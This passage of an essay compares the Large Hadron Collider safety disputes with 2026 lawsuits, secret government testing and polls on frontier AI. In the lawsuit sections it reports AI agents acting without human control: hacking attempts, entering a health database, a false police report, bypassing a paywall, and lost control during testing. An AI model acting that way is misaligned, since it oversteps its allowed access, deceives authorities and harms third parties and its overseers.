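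Outsiders also know little about what has already gone wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) described an investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of the incidents the investigators had examined were not known to have caused any real harm. The totals differ so much partly because they cover different companies and kinds of behaviour. Without a public list of incidents, outsiders cannot work out how many were serious.

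### Government tests that the public cannot see

No outside regulator had to decide whether the LHC's collisions were safe, but the US government has taken a larger part in deciding whether AI models are released. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not require a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

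The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose information about the framework. This makes it hard for the public to know which dangers the testers look for or what result would lead them to block a model.

CERN's reviewers had a stake in the answer, but anyone could read their reasoning. Government testers do not work for the company whose AI model they check, and the government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. But a secret test can reassure only people who already trust the government, and it can do little to produce a scientific consensus because other scientists cannot examine it.

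### The new lawsuits

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself.

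Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. They also got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia.

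California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- Using AI systems to improve AI systems, in a cycle known as recursive self-improvement.
- Developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that is broadly as capable as a person).
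- Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
- Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
- Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

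Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and in late September it asked for a temporary injunction. In the motion, Florida called OpenAI's technology a "reckless, unacceptably risky product", according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing the technology further without safeguards approved by a third party. This is less than a ban, and it addresses Johnson's complaint that CERN's own physicists reviewed its safety. Eight states brought a separate case against OpenAI in October. In mid-November, Florida's motion was still pending, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit.

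The table compares the obstacles that defeated the collider's opponents with the position in the AI cases.

| Obstacle in the collider cases | Position in the AI cases |
|---|---|
| CERN had immunity in its host countries | The defendants are mostly ordinary companies, with no such immunity |
| A US court order against US agencies would not have stopped CERN | The plaintiffs are suing the developers themselves |
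| The only harm the plaintiffs could point to was in the future | The plaintiffs allege that AI agents have already broken into computer systems |
| CERN denied that there was any danger | Leaders of the companies have publicly warned of danger |
| No law prohibited switching on a collider | The plaintiffs say that the companies are breaking existing state laws |
| A judge thought the dispute belonged in politics | A judge could take the same view |

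Wagner lost his appeal partly because a speculative fear did not give him standing in federal court, but state courts have their own rules on standing. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits claim a loss of their own because they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which also concerned the Unfair Competition Law. The state's attorney general can sue under that law without having suffered a loss.

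Even if the nonprofits have standing, the remedy they want goes far beyond the harm they say has already happened. Breaking into a hospital database is a familiar kind of wrong, and a judge could respond by ordering the companies to contain their agents properly while still allowing them to build more capable ones. To justify a complete halt, the judge would probably have to accept that better containment would not be enough, which depends on predictions on which AI researchers disagree.

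Bonta's case avoids this difficulty. In his complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A judge could agree without having an opinion about extinction. The resulting order might make a loss of control less likely, but it would not necessarily stop anyone from building superintelligence.

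The nonprofits also rely on the companies' own words. Bot Mutiny notes that the nonprofits' complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Dario Amodei's 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". These statements would make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as speculative, as the US government did in the LHC case. But the statements show only what the speakers believed, and a judge would still want to know how Amodei arrived at 25 per cent.

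The companies have procedural defences too. OpenAI has been fighting to keep Florida's case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Judges may also decide that Congress should settle the matter, as Helen Gillmor did in Hawaii. Swenson reported that Congress had not regulated AI but might do so after Democrats won control in November.

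OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time, but it is unclear whether the lawsuits were the reason. Bot Mutiny, summarising a Reuters report, says the company paused after Florida's filing. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, reported that OpenAI had paused a week earlier. Walker and Lotz, reporting the motion, also described the pause as recently announced. The pause therefore probably came before the motion, but it came after Florida's original suit in June.

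In a different lawsuit, AI users in Florida and California allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the users win, it may become legally risky for companies to agree on a pause, even if each of them thinks one is necessary. CERN could have postponed the LHC without making an agreement with a competitor, so it would not have faced this risk.

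### What people tell pollsters

Fear of AI is more common than fear of the collider seems to have been. In one poll, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

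In New Zealand's 2008 survey, at most 27 per cent of respondents were moderately or very concerned that a black hole would end the world. The two surveys were done in different countries and offered different answer choices, and "somewhat concerned" may include people who rarely think about the subject, but the gap is probably too large for the wording alone to explain.

These answers do not show how people would vote on a ban. Someone who fears for human survival may still want the medical benefits. The Future of Life Institute's own polling came closer to the question. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. But campaigners can word their own polls favourably, and people often answer differently after hearing the arguments against a proposal.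 The polls are better evidence of a lack of strong public buy-in than of how most people would vote on a ban.

### Could a vote have stopped a safe machine?

If most people opposed the LHC, as Ellis's poll suggested, a vote in the summer of 2008 in the countries paying for it might have stopped a machine that all the evidence since indicates was safe. Physicists would then have had to find the Higgs boson some other way or do without it. Few voters could have followed the calculations about white dwarfs, and many would have heard more about the end of the world than about the safety review. On this argument, a vote is a poor way to find out whether a machine is dangerous, because it measures how frightened people are.

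This is a serious objection to holding a vote in the middle of a panic, but it is weaker if people vote after a credible review. CERN released its main safety documents less than three months before the start-up. If it had asked outsiders to check the work a year or two earlier, and explained which dangers observation had ruled out, more people might have accepted the result. The New Zealand survey gives this some support, because most people there were not very worried even without such a process. But a good review cannot guarantee consent, since some people will distrust any experts who have an interest in the field.

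Elected governments can already stop a collider without showing that it is dangerous. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, and CERN's member governments could likewise have refused to pay for the LHC. If voters may refuse a collider through their representatives because it costs too much, it is hard to see why they should have no say when it might kill them. The member governments' approval of the LHC is weak evidence that the public consented to that risk, because they approved it before the public or the physicists had heard that it might make black holes, and because delegates to the CERN Council rarely have to defend their votes in an election.

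The usual argument for letting experts decide is also weaker when the experts admit a risk. In 2008 the objectors and the physicists disagreed about a fact, whether the collider could destroy the Earth, and voters had no special knowledge that would have helped to settle it. With AI, two people could both accept a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, yet one would take that chance to cure diseases and the other would not. A computer scientist could not show that either is mistaken, because they disagree about what is worth risking. A public vote against superintelligence would therefore not have to overrule the experts.

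Refusing can cost lives as well. The following figures are invented. Suppose that superintelligence would save a million lives a year, and that voters delay it by ten years. The delay costs 10 million lives. As a share of 8 billion people, that is

10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125 per cent

The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent could easily believe that ten years of safety research would do that. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01 per cent would have to conclude that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction worthwhile. Delaying the LHC would have had little comparable downside, because nobody expected the collider to save a million lives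 a year.

A referendum also leaves open whose consent is needed. CERN had 20 member states in 2008, but a growing black hole would have killed people in every country, including those with no vote on CERN's Council. *The perpetual technological cage*, by one of the signers, argued that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share its risks but only some will get its benefits. American polls cannot show that people elsewhere agree, and nobody has proposed a practical way for all of them to vote.

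### One collider and many developers

The LHC would have been easy to stop, because it was a single machine and a majority of the states on the CERN Council could have kept it switched off. Nobody else could have run the same experiment. Johnson notes that the nearest rival, the Tevatron in Illinois, reached only a seventh of the LHC's design energy. Stopping the LHC would therefore have prevented any danger from the experiment for many years.

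The limit would also have been easy to define. Schröter asked the German government to hold the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached, a limit anyone could have checked in TeV. AI capability has no comparable unit. If a judge granted the nonprofits' request, the court would have to decide which tests show that one system is more capable than another. A model might be better at biology and worse at hacking, and a company could argue that an improvement was only a new tool attached to an old model. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban would also have to define in advance how close a developer may come to building one.

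Stopping AI would mean stopping many organisations, some of them beyond the reach of an American judge. The nonprofits sued five groups of companies, but an order against all five would leave developers in China free to continue. Swenson reported that President Trump has promoted rapid development to stay ahead of China, although Trump has said he is open to more safeguards. A company or country that paused alone might give up its lead without making anyone safer, which is a reason to seek agreement between countries, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But if the leading developers are well ahead, a pause among them alone would still delay the most advanced systems until the others caught up.

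AI also involves far more money. CERN's budget in 2008 was a little over $900 million, according to Johnson, and nobody was counting on a financial return. AI companies expect enormous profits, and even the campaigners acknowledge in their statement on superintelligence that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. With such large benefits at stake, a mistaken ban would sacrifice more than halting the LHC would have. The benefits also give companies, investors and governments a stronger reason to accept a weak safety case. The US government tests the most advanced models while trying to win a race to build them, so it is not the disinterested reviewer that Kent wanted for colliders.
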